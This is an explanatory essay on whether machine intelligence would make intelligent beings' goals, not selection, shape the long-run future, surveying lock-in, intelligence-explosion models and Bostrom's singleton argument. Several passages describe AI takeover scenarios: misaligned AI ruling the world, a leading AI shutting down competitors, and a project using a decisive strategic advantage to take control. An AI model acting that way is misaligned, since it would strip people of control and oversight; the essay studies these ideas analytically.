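# Would machine intelligence permanently shift control of the future from evolution to the goals of intelligent beings?

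## What the claim says and what would have to be true

Several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that machines at least as intelligent as humans would permanently change what determines the long-run future, from evolution to the goals of intelligent beings, human or artificial. Evolution produced every species, including humans, without aiming at anything. Human aims already explain much of what happens on the planet's surface, but people die, disagree and compete with one another, and nobody planned the general course of history. Machines that could do everything people do might allow such goals to determine that course.

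Evolution makes antibiotic-resistant bacteria common because resistant cells survive and divide while the others die, even though nobody wants this result. A bridge, by contrast, stands because people wanted to cross the river, and it will keep standing only while somebody pays to maintain it. In *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano makes the same point about a building. He adds that as human abilities have grown, deliberate action has tended to gain ground on undirected processes such as asteroid strikes and continental drift. Goals already matter, then, and the dispute is over whether they would come to determine the outcome.

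But towns with bridges may trade more than towns without them, grow richer and absorb their neighbours. Someone would still have designed each bridge for a purpose, but competition would determine which kind of town became common. Much of the disagreement about machines is about cases like this.

### The terms

Natural selection is the goalless process by which heritable variants that leave more copies become more common. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: individuals vary, the variation affects how many offspring they leave, and the offspring inherit it. None of these conditions requires genes or cells, so *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on whether natural selection will act on advanced AI, calls the process substrate-neutral, meaning that it starts wherever the conditions hold. Competitive selection is the same process acting on anything that competes and leaves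 copies, such as firms, states, customs or AI systems.

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2025) discusses the spread of farming as a case of competitive selection. A given piece of land fed more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farming societies were larger and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. No one was in a position to choose whether the change happened, and Assadi thinks most people would probably have declined it if they could.

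A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. A person is one at least some of the time, and a chess program is one within its game. An agent's values are the outcomes it tends to bring about when it has the power to do so. This definition leaves out what the agent feels or professes and whether it is conscious, so an organisation can have values too. Christiano imagines an organisation that keeps pursuing its goals, by lobbying and developing technology, after the last human who shared them has gone. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) similarly defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

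Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does all or nearly all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Cost matters because a machine that matched a good engineer at a hundred times the salary would leave most work, and most decisions, with humans. Superintelligence, a term popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect far beyond the best humans in nearly every field, including writing novels and persuading people. Much of the argument needs only AGI. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman leave superintelligence aside because they do not think their case depends on it.

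### A weak reading and a strong one

The weak reading of the claim is that deliberate design replaces mutation and selection as the main source of new things. This happened long ago for tools and buildings, and AGI would extend it to minds. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill expects that most of the beings people create after AGI will be AI systems, and that their makers will be able to choose their preferences.

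On the strong reading, competition also stops determining which values hold power. This requires much more to be true, because a world can have many designers without anyone controlling its future.

Assadi describes a world in which the weak reading would be true and the strong one false. Digital minds have become the planet's main inhabitants and decision-makers, and they can copy themselves easily and alter themselves to suit their work. Under uncontrolled competition they would get better at their jobs, perhaps by concentrating harder, enjoying the work more, or becoming more afraid of doing it badly. Traits that did not help would tend to disappear, much as whales and dolphins lost their feet. In an extreme version, which Assadi takes from Bostrom, the minds lose conscious experience because it brings no economic advantage. Each alteration along the way could still be deliberate, competent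 engineering.

The differences between competitors need not be large. Suppose two kinds of digital worker start in equal numbers and share a fixed stock of computers. One kind cares only about its work, the other also cares about music, and each year the first leaves 0.1 percent more copies relative to the second. After about 6,900 years, the first kind outnumbers the music lovers by a thousand to one (1.001 multiplied by itself 6,900 times is roughly 1,000). That is a short time compared with the millions of years that these arguments concern. But this result assumes that the advantage comes from the values themselves and that it persists. If the music lovers could see what was happening and work just as hard now in order to have music later, the ratio would stay at one to one.

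The strong reading can therefore be true even if firms and states compete as fiercely as before, so long as the winners are no more likely to hold one set of values than another. Decoupling means that competition no longer affects which values hold power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention one way this could happen, which is for AI systems to be equally good at gathering resources and defending themselves whatever their final goals.

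The opposite of the strong reading is what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, one that competition has pushed in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The comparison is with what the dominant actors would have done if they had been able to choose deliberately before the competition began. A compromise that several powers reach by bargaining therefore counts as chosen, even if none of them loves it. So does competition that somebody sets up for a purpose, as when a government lets businesses compete for customers because it wants cheap goods. Even a world that bred its machines by mutation and selection could satisfy the strong reading if its rulers had picked breeding as a method and kept control of what it was for. The definition also doesn't imply that an evolutionary future must be bad.

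### What "permanently" means

Writers usually call a permanent change like this lock-in, and they define it in at least two ways that give different answers in important cases.

Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), uses the idea of lock-in to classify catastrophes. Humanity loses its potential when it gets locked into a bad set of futures, which could mean extinction, a collapse with no recovery, or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form. Lock-in occurs when key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change", a phrase Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote from the book.

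They define lock-in in terms of uncertainty rather than impossibility. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have any real chance afterwards. The uncertainty is that of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats the weather and the DNA of future people as random. The case that matters most for the present claim is what they call global value lock-in. Before it, powerful actors might have ended up holding many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. "Permanent" means until that civilisation ends, although lock-ins that last only some millions of years also count if they make a substantial difference to how well the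 future goes.

The two definitions of lock-in differ on a government whose leaders do not age, could easily repeal its founding laws, and have held the same values for ten thousand years, which give them no reason to repeal anything. The laws are not locked in by Ord's wording, since the leaders could easily change them, but they are by the definition based on uncertainty, as soon as a well-informed observer could predict that the leaders never will. MacAskill regards such rulers as a central example of what lock-in ought to mean, and prefers the second definition because it includes them. Finnveden and colleagues have a further reason to avoid Ord's. Calling a change impossible requires saying for whom, which is difficult when some of the actors are machines built to dislike the change. It is not obvious whether such a machine has the option and declines it or never had the option.

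The definition based on uncertainty has drawbacks too. It groups a dictator's hasty decree with the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and would still listen to a new argument. It also has no sharp boundary, because "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction in it are matters of degree. MacAskill accepts this and treats lock-in as a large amount of predictable dependence on earlier events. The looser definition is still more useful for the question of evolution against goals, because the claim predicts powerful agents who could change course and do not.

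However, evidence that the future will lock in, or settle into a fixed shape, is not by itself evidence that anyone's goals will determine that shape. *AGI and Lock-in* gives an example in which independent groups send waves of space colonists in different directions until worldwide coordination becomes permanently impossible, which could lock in competition. Ord has a similar category, the undesired dystopia. *What is lock in*, a survey of definitions by Formation Research, describes it as a world that people do not want but can hardly coordinate to change.

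### Four propositions

The strong and permanent version of the claim is true only if four things are:

1. AGI arrives this century.
2. It gains most of the power to shape events.
3. Competition stops determining which values hold power.
4. That state lasts.

Each proposition is conditional on the earlier ones, so the probability of the whole claim is the product of these conditional probabilities. Someone who gave each of the four steps 80 percent, assuming the steps before it, would end up at about 41 percent. People who are fairly confident of every step can easily overlook how much less likely the whole claim is.

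The first proposition includes a date because the writers who defend the claim think the change could come that soon. If AGI came later, the shift would be delayed, but this wouldn't refute the rest of the claim. Lock-in may not require full AGI, since Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman find it plausible that AI well below human level in some areas would be enough to make institutions extremely stable.

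Power could pass to AI systems without any of them seizing it. Christiano asks readers to imagine a minority of seven billion people trying to manage the equivalent of seven trillion knowledge workers, and then seventy trillion. He argues that close human management becomes less plausible as the numbers grow, and that systems left to run on their own outnumber and outperform the supervised ones. The argument rests on quantities rather than observation, and Christiano labels it speculative. He also thinks that political regulation or agreement among researchers could prevent machines from steering society by their own values. The second proposition requires only that AI systems make most of the decisions that matter, including those they make faithfully on somebody's behalf.

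The third proposition separates the strong reading from the weak one. If it fails while the first two hold, the result is something like Assadi's digital minds, where machines run the world but competition determines its direction.

The fourth proposition requires a permanent reprieve from competition, not just a long one. Assadi points out that a world government could last a million years before breaking up into rival states, and that this would be only a tiny fraction of the time left to life on Earth. Even without a rival, an institution might suffer value drift, in which its values change unintentionally over time or from one generation to the next. *AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about this proposition and concludes that AGI would make lasting stability feasible. It notes that feasible does not mean likely, and allows that one could make a reasonable case for a Darwinian future instead.

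None of the four propositions specifies whose goals prevail. If alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, succeeds, the goals in power might be those of an electorate or of one dictator. If it fails, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that misaligned AI could end up ruling the world as people keep building more capable systems. The goals of intelligent beings would still have replaced selection. Assadi asks the narrower question of whether humanity will have chosen its future by way of AGI, which requires that some group of humans at some point decided what goals the machines would have. A future under misaligned machines could satisfy all four propositions and fail that test, so the claim can be true even if the outcome is bad.

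Eliezer Yudkowsky comes closest to holding the whole claim. He argues that an AI able to redesign itself would search for solutions far faster than evolution or human research has. Bostrom holds the claim only conditionally. He thinks selection among machine minds could continue, and could remove much of what people value, unless it were controlled by a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top level. Christiano thinks competition could stop shaping values without a singleton, but only if agents care enough about the distant future and can pass their goals on to their successors, whether copies or new designs.

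## The argument from faster search and self-improvement

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the observation that evolution and human thought both produce things that would almost never arise by chance. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, first published in 2008 as *Optimization and the Singularity*, uses the example of a car. If someone shuffled a car's parts at random, the result would almost certainly not roll. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements make a working car, and Yudkowsky calls any process that can reach such unlikely results an optimization process. Natural selection is one because it produces organisms far better at copying themselves than a random string of DNA would be, even though it has no purpose in mind, as engineers do.

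Yudkowsky measures the power of such a process in bits. Suppose that only one arrangement in a million works as well as the one found. Halving a million options about twenty times leaves one, so the result counts as about 20 bits of optimization (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000,000 is 19.9). One in a trillion would be about 40. The figure depends on which arrangements count as possible and how they are ranked, and it ignores how long the search took. His definition of intelligence does take effort into account. In the technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he treats intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure.

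### Slow selection and fixed brains

Yudkowsky uses a standard result from population genetics to show how slow selection is. If a new mutation gives its bearers an average fitness of 1 + s, compared with 1 for the rest of the population, it has a probability of only about 2s of spreading to everyone. If it does spread, this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size.

The formula gives 768 generations for a mutation with a 3 percent advantage to spread through a population of 100,000, or about 19,000 years if generations are 25 years apart. About 94 percent of such mutations disappear instead. Population size has little effect on the time, which rises only to 875 generations in a population of 500,000.

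Many mutations can spread at once, so selection as a whole is faster than this single case suggests. But mutations that depend on one another have to spread in sequence. If mutation B helps only creatures that already have A, selection can't favour B until A is common. Selection also has no foresight, so it rarely reaches designs whose half-finished versions are useless. Freely rotating wheels are efficient but have evolved only a handful of times. A programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interlocking parts in an afternoon. The programmer relies on languages and tools that took other people decades to build, but decades are still short compared with 19,000 years for one mutation to spread.

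The argument so far describes something that has already happened, and an AI that only invented faster than people would continue the trend. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay adds a point about what each process can change in itself. Evolution produced cats, which are far more complicated than the cycle of mutation, recombination and reproduction behind them, but cats never altered that cycle. A few products of evolution did alter it, notably cells, DNA and sex, and biologists use them to divide the history of life. Writing and science have likewise changed how people think, but nobody has rebuilt the brain. Today's scientists have the same prefrontal cortex and cerebellum as the first farmers. Yudkowsky uses the term "protected level" for a part of the process that runs unchanged in the background.

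An AI that fully understood its own program could change every part of itself that does the optimizing. It could improve the methods it uses to search for improvements, then use the better methods to find more. A weak AI would fail at this, as a chimpanzee would fail to redesign its own brain, but a capable enough one might improve at a rate unprecedented in Earth's history. Yudkowsky concedes that this is reasoning by analogy and can support qualitative predictions at most.

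### Returns on reinvested intelligence

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow. Yudkowsky thinks a much less capable machine could start the process, since natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. He also considers the explosion uncertain, because it depends on how much each gain in intelligence speeds up the next.

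A simple equation for this is dI/dt = cI^k, where I is the level of intelligence, t is time, c sets the general pace, and k measures how strongly the present level affects the rate of improvement. Toby Ord works through the same equation, using different letters, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If k is between 0 and 1, intelligence keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If k is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. If k is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The table shows this for a system that starts at a level of 1, with c set at 0.1 per year.

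| k | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |

In the last case the curve reaches infinity after ten years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. The model would stop fitting at some point, though perhaps only after a very large rise.

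Ord also argues that the equation makes such growth look easier than it is. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real improvements come in rounds that each take time. A new way of manufacturing chips may take decades, a better way of training a model months, and a change to the software around the model seconds. If rounds cannot be shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit before any given date, so growth cannot reach infinity by then, however large the gain from each round. Growth can still be faster than exponential for a while. Ord finds it plausible that progress would start as an exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI took over the work, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter, then level off.

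The first nuclear reactor, Yudkowsky's introductory example, shows how much these delays matter. In Chicago in 1942, each neutron in the pile led on average to 1.0006 others. The reaction doubled only every two minutes, because it needed the small share of neutrons that emerged late to keep growing. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same multiplication, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

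Yudkowsky expects AI to resemble the faster case. It could rewrite its own code or rent more computers without waiting for a new chip factory. He compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1 percent an hour. If the gains can be reinvested every hour, the second grows more than six-thousandfold in a year.

Yudkowsky's evidence that the returns would be high comes largely from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. Brain size appears to have grown at a steady or slightly increasing rate. The human brain also uses about a fifth of the body's energy, yet brains got bigger as their design improved, which suggests that better design made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Yudkowsky argues that if blind selection could get steady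 returns from roughly steady pressure, a mind that used its own growing intelligence to improve itself should do so at an increasing rate.

However, the selection pressure probably wasn't steady. Yudkowsky accepts that competition among early humans came to depend more on brains, so stronger selection may explain some of the apparent acceleration. Fossils are also evidence of how hard it was to reach human intelligence, which may be a poor guide to how hard it is to go beyond it. He replies that there is no known reason for the difficulty to rise sharply at the human level, and that humans are unlikely to be near the best possible design, since most can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. This makes it plausible that machines could go well past us, but it doesn't establish the value of k.

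### Harder ideas and other bottlenecks

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that nobody has justified the growth rates an intelligence explosion needs. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that self-improving machines would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. If intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, a thousandfold rise would take almost 350 years. In Bostrom's 2014 model, it takes just under 18 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, because fast growth often stops. A 1960 projection had the world's population becoming infinite by 2026, while the forecasts he cites have it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

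He also points out that ideas tend to get harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but the amount of research behind each improvement rose eighteenfold.

The chip figures can be used against his argument, though. Capacity that doubles every two years grows about three-million-fold in 43 years, while the research needed for each doubling grew only eighteenfold. The number of human researchers did not grow as fast as chip capacity, but the number of researchers running on the chips could have, and then the supply of research would have grown far faster than the need for it.

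Ord gives the general condition, using a model from the economist Charles Jones. One number, λ, measures how much adding researchers speeds up research. It equals 1 if doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress, and is lower if they duplicate one another's work. A second number, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the researchers are AI programs, and every gain in efficiency lets the same computers run more of them, then k equals 1 + λ − β. Falling research productivity therefore doesn't by itself rule out an explosion, because growth can still accelerate so long as λ is larger than β. The chip figures imply that β is only about a fifth of λ (the logarithm of 18 divided by the logarithm of three million), though this estimate covers one technology over one period and leaves out the money and factories that the chips also required.

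According to a summary of his paper, Thorstad also disputes Bostrom's assumption that machine intelligence had been doubling every 18 months, arguing that decades of exponentially better hardware brought much smaller gains in intelligence. In chess, the usual example, exponential growth in computing power produces only linear growth in a program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength.

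But Ord points out that the Elo scale is logarithmic. Each 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so steady progress in points is exponential progress in odds. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had a rating of about 2,700. Yudkowsky compares it with a later program, Deep Rybka 3, which reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. That difference gives the later program odds of about 18 to 1, and it came from better software. This is a reply to the objection that progress in chess was slow, but it also supports Thorstad's demand that people who speak of a thousandfold rise in intelligence explain what they are measuring.

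Magnus Vinding questions whether machines that design machines would be new. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, he argues that people have always used their latest tools to make the next ones. His example, borrowed from the software engineer Ramez Naam, is Intel, whose engineers design chips on computers. Faster chips make those computers more powerful, and the computers then take over more of the design work. Intel has had this feedback loop for decades, and its growth has slowed.

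The natural reply is that Intel's loop always depended on human brains, which stayed the same. Suppose people do a tenth of the work on a new chip and computers do the rest. Even if the computers became infinitely fast, the whole job would go only ten times faster, because the human part would take as long as before. A loop like that can run for decades without explosive growth, so it is weak evidence about what would happen once no human part was left.

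The same arithmetic also supports Vinding, who expects other bottlenecks to limit progress. A million times as many software designers would still need hardware and energy, and many machines already run at 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so their efficiency can double only once or twice more. On this view, intelligence can grow explosively only if the whole economy can too.

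Yudkowsky partly answers this by arguing that an AI could gain a lot from existing computers. He offers no measurement, but suspects that very little of humanity's brainpower goes into the core of any scientific problem, after subtracting non-scientists, duplicated work and time spent on other things. If so, a well-funded project might be able to buy as much effective thinking as the rest of the world devotes to improving AI. The argument concerns software, so it does little to show that factories and power stations could grow at the same pace.

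### What AI research shows so far

AI systems now take part in their own development. Ord's examples include programs that found better ways to train neural networks and multiply matrices, and more recent ones that write code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. He calls this partial automation, and notes that leading companies talk of having an AI do more and more of the work of building its successor. Vinding is therefore right that the change is gradual at the start, but the human share of the work, which held Intel's loop to human speed, is shrinking.

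It is harder to tell how much faster research is going as a result. One widely used measure of AI ability is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for a system to complete it with a given reliability. These horizons have grown exponentially in recent years, and perhaps faster. However, companies also bought more chips and hired more people over the same period, so the trend doesn't show how much AI contributed. Ord adds that the horizon could rise to infinity without the system matching a human. The system would be perfectly reliable at the kind of computer work in the test, but it might still be poor at learning from few examples or having new ideas.

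k is hard to estimate because researchers would have to compare the effort put into AI software with the resulting progress, and both are hard to measure. If k is near 1, a small error could change the prediction from growth that fades to growth that explodes. Ord treats an estimate above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it, because returns can change later. Even visible acceleration can be misleading. If some measure of AI grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach infinity. Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report how long each round of improvement takes, because an explosion depends heavily on those times.

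Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving AI would either get stuck without outside help or break through into rapid growth, with perhaps only a narrow range between the two. Since 2013 there has instead been a long period in which people and AI systems improve AI together. This doesn't refute him, because he was describing a system left to itself, but his two outcomes don't apply to this case. He also imagined an AI solving protein structure prediction only after a run of self-improvement, as a step towards advanced nanotechnology. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem in 2020 without general superintelligence, as a specialised program that could do little else.

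The claim about evolution and goals may also not require an explosion in the strict sense. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster, with no change in the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Thorstad's doubts about thousandfold rises in intelligence don't rule this out.

### One leader or many

High returns could go to one system or be spread across many. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson mainly debated this question in 2008, in an exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson expected the gains to spread across an economy in which no single system got far ahead of the rest. He mostly pictured a society of uploads, which are working computer emulations of particular human brains. Anyone with spare hardware could copy a skilled worker, and the world economy might double every month to a year, compared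 with about every fifteen years now.

Their disagreement was partly about method. Hanson based his forecast on growth rates from earlier transitions such as farming and industry, and distrusted new theories about situations far from experience. Yudkowsky replied that a measured trend lasts only as long as its causes do. Human engineers doubled the speed of computers about every eighteen months, but he argued that engineers who thought a million times faster would surely not need eighteen months for the next doubling. He also thought that Hanson's model missed the most important changes, because it increased the number of human-level minds but left out larger or better-designed ones. Hanson answered that he could leave a factor out of a model without thinking it negligible.

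Yudkowsky argues that whether one AI system would pull ahead of the others depends on whether its improvements would spread to them. The most advanced country doesn't keep moving further ahead, even though knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, because knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia's at 3 percent, since China could easily adopt what others had already worked out. Early humans did leave chimpanzees behind, because no genes passed between the two.

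Discoveries would spread between AI projects if the systems were similar enough to use one another's improvements, and if their owners could earn more by selling a discovery than by keeping it. A novelist, for example, earns more by selling a book to hundreds of thousands of readers than by keeping the only copy. Discoveries would stay within each project if there were only a few projects, each secretive and built too differently to use the others' discoveries. Yudkowsky suggests that in that case a seven-day lead could grow large enough for the leading AI to shut down its competitors.

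He leans towards the single leader, mainly because he expects very high returns and partly because AI designs in 2013 were so varied. He admits that chess programs improved faster once their authors began to share code, which moved him towards Hanson's view. Designs have since become less varied, as the leading companies all train large neural networks by broadly similar methods. This also supports Hanson's view.

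The exponent k also determines whether a leader pulls further ahead of its rival. If two projects share nothing and follow the same curve six months apart, the ratio of their capabilities shrinks towards one when k is below 1, stays constant when k is 1, and grows when k is above 1. In the table's example with k equal to 2, the leader is only 10 percent ahead after five years, but it is twice as capable as its rival after nine and a half years and six times as capable about five months later. This assumes the projects share nothing, since a rival that could copy the leader's discoveries would no longer be six months behind. Ord agrees that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that one winner takes everything.

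If Yudkowsky's argument is sound, it establishes the weak reading of the claim, that deliberate design becomes the main source of new things. This holds whether there is one leading system or a million, and whether or not k is above 1.

Competition could still determine which values hold power, as it does among Assadi's digital minds. In Yudkowsky's own scenario with many systems, they end up trading extensively but not coordinating globally. Better design might speed up selection among these systems, since competitors would try more new variants each year. Humans might not share in the growth, because a discovery that improves an AI program can't simply be installed in a brain.

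The strong reading holds only if one system, or a coalition that acts together, gets far ahead of everyone else. Its preferences could then decide most of what followed, and the result would be a singleton. Yudkowsky thinks the outcome may be close enough that policy could change it, for example by giving a well-intentioned project more researchers and computers than its rivals. The leader would also have to use its greater ability to restrain its rivals before they caught up, because a leader that only grew rich would still have competitors.

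## The argument that only a single world authority could stop selection

If no AI project gets far enough ahead to restrain its rivals, machine minds will go on competing with one another. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues that this competition could speed up selection instead of ending it. It might produce ever more complex and capable minds while eliminating everything people value, and in that case only a singleton, a single world authority, could prevent that outcome.

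He does not predict this outcome, and he sees no strong reason for or against assuming that selection would run in that direction. He argues against the belief that people can trust evolution because it has gone well so far. Even if life had died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, intelligent beings would still look back on a successful history, because they could exist only on the remaining planets. And even if evolution was bound to produce humans, it need not continue in a direction they would like.

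### Minds that copy themselves

Human reproduction is slow because most people do not want as many descendants as possible and because children take about fifteen years to reach sexual maturity. If people did want as many descendants as possible, they would donate sperm or eggs whenever they could. Both limits can change. The Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control, averaged nine children per woman. An upload would have no childhood, since a copy starts with all the skills of the original, and Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less.

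No economy could grow as fast as a population of uploads that copied themselves freely. A government that allowed this and guaranteed every upload a minimum income would soon go bankrupt. Without limits on copying, average income would fall until most minds could barely pay for the computers that ran them. Thomas Malthus expected something similar for human workers, and Bostrom thinks the last two centuries went better only because people breed slowly and choose small families. Settling space would not help for long, because even if settlers travelled at the speed of light, the resources within reach would grow polynomially while a freely copying population would grow exponentially.

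Bostrom describes two ways in which selection among such minds could go wrong. In the one he calls the mindless outsourcers, uploads begin to buy mental functions from specialist modules extracted from other uploaded minds. An upload might rent arithmetic first, then language, then the management of its own life. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking lose ground to more efficient competitors. The economy ends up as a mass of connected modules, possibly with no one conscious anywhere in it. Most people already assume that a corporation has no feelings beyond those of its staff, and by the same reasoning an economy made up only of such modules might have no feelings at all.

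If the modules work best in bundles about the size of a human mind, minds like ours would persist. Bostrom considers this possible but sees no good reason to count on it.

In the other scenario, "all work and no fun", the minds stay conscious but lose most of what makes consciousness worth having. Humour, love, games and friendship were useful to our ancestors, but the fittest worker of the future might do only dull, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents", after the Greek word for flourishing, for conscious minds that still pursue things like humour and love for their own sake.

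Selection might preserve some of these activities as a form of display. A peacock's tail is useful because only a healthy bird can grow one, and a poem or a joke may show mental ability in the same way. Bostrom doubts that this would save them. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need. An auditor might also inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities, much as a lender today trusts a bank statement over an expensive watch as evidence of wealth. And many displays are wasteful, like the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed their wealth.

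The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is more hopeful about what would survive. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he agrees that competition would probably return as soon as one machine lineage copied itself exponentially, but notes that evolution often rewards cooperation and might favour benevolence, loyalty or artistic taste. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argues that selection among related copies would favour groups whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might make worldwide agreement easier, but they might also be better at overriding human values.

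### How long a takeover would take

Suppose that minds bent on growth start with 1 percent of the world's resources, and that their holdings grow 1 percentage point a year faster than everyone else's. For them to hold 99 percent, the ratio of their holdings to everyone else's must rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. This would take ln(9,801)/0.01 years, or about 920. They would hold half after about 460 years.

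Faster copying shortens this if the same 1 percent advantage comes with each round of copying instead of each year.

| Length of one round | From 1% to 50% of resources | From 1% to 99% of resources |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 460 years | 920 years |
| A month | 38 years | 77 years |
| A week | 9 years | 18 years |
| A day | 15 months | 2.5 years |

The lower rows rest on the strong assumption that computers change hands as fast as software copies itself. A mind that can copy itself every day gains nothing if it has no machine on which to run the copy. The speed of selection would therefore depend on how quickly the growing minds could buy, build or seize hardware.

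They might also come to dominate without taking anything from anyone. Suppose the law protected property, and everyone else's wealth grew at 2 percent a year while theirs grew at 3. After 920 years everyone else would own only 1 percent of the total, despite being nearly a hundred million times richer than at the start. Physical limits would stop growth long before that, but the shares could shift greatly first. Bostrom would still count this as a disaster, because the growing minds would have used up space, sunlight and matter that others could have put to better use. He also doubts that the slower group could protect its property forever from such powerful neighbours.

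### Why prevention is not enough

Bostrom considers whether people could stop such minds from arising. Copying errors are easy to prevent, since software can check a copy against the original before anyone runs it. But minds also change by learning, encountering new ideas and adding abilities, and uploads that swap modules could produce combinations nobody foresaw. A society that wanted to prevent all these changes might have to ban experiments and self-improvement altogether, which Bostrom thinks would itself be bad.

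Prevention would also work only if no one wanted to multiply at the start. Bostrom is sure that some people alive now would happily upload, make many copies and give up their leisure to get ahead. Starting with fewer such people would not delay them much. If they began with a millionth of all resources instead of a hundredth, the calculation above would give them 99 percent after about 1,840 years, only twice as long. Bostrom therefore treats prevention as a supplement, for example through laws against building powerful AI systems that are hostile to human values.

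The remaining option is to change what is profitable. Laws and institutions are part of the environment that determines who prospers, so a government could tax outsourcing and use the money to subsidise eudaemonic minds. This would cost less than a ban, because outsourcing may be the best way to do many jobs. The government would not need to get rid of every other kind of mind. Robots without feelings could own property and do useful work, provided they did not take over the places where eudaemonic agents live.

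Private money probably could not achieve the same result. A million people might want such minds to exist in the distant future, but each person's contribution would make almost no difference, so each would spend the money on something else. Values may also change between generations, and the more productive minds could rob the others or lobby for laws in their own favour.

But a subsidy of this kind makes a country poorer than it could be. If one state taxes outsourcing and grows by 2 percent a year, while another does not and grows by 3 percent, the calculation that applied to minds now applies to the two states. The tax may work perfectly inside the first state, but selection continues between states. Bostrom adds that the first state might foresee this and drop the tax before another state overtook it. The effects of selection could then appear almost at once, without the centuries of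 competition normally needed to produce them.

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because a power with outside rivals would lose ground to them if it did not maximise its output. As Bostrom (2005) defines it in *What is a Singleton?*, a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that enforced a few rules and otherwise stayed out of sight, or a moral code whose followers enforced it on everyone else. People inside a singleton could still disagree and compete, as citizens of a democracy do.

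Bostrom also considers how eudaemonic agents might survive without anyone planning it. A less efficient species usually dies out, but intelligent minds can form alliances, and advanced ones might bind themselves to these permanently. If war broke out, some eudaemonic agents could negotiate a place on the winning side and then be safe for good. But an all-powerful alliance that nobody could leave would itself be a kind of singleton, and it would have emerged only after a terrible war.

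### The route through a technological lead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom examines how one AI project might create a singleton. He calls a lead in technology and other resources a "decisive strategic advantage" if it is large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. Whether any project gets one depends largely on how fast AI improves and how easily rivals can obtain the leader's discoveries, two questions on which Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed.

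A project could also have such an advantage and not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to conquer the world. Bostrom thinks a machine might hold back less, because it would not have a human government's internal divisions or aversion to risk.

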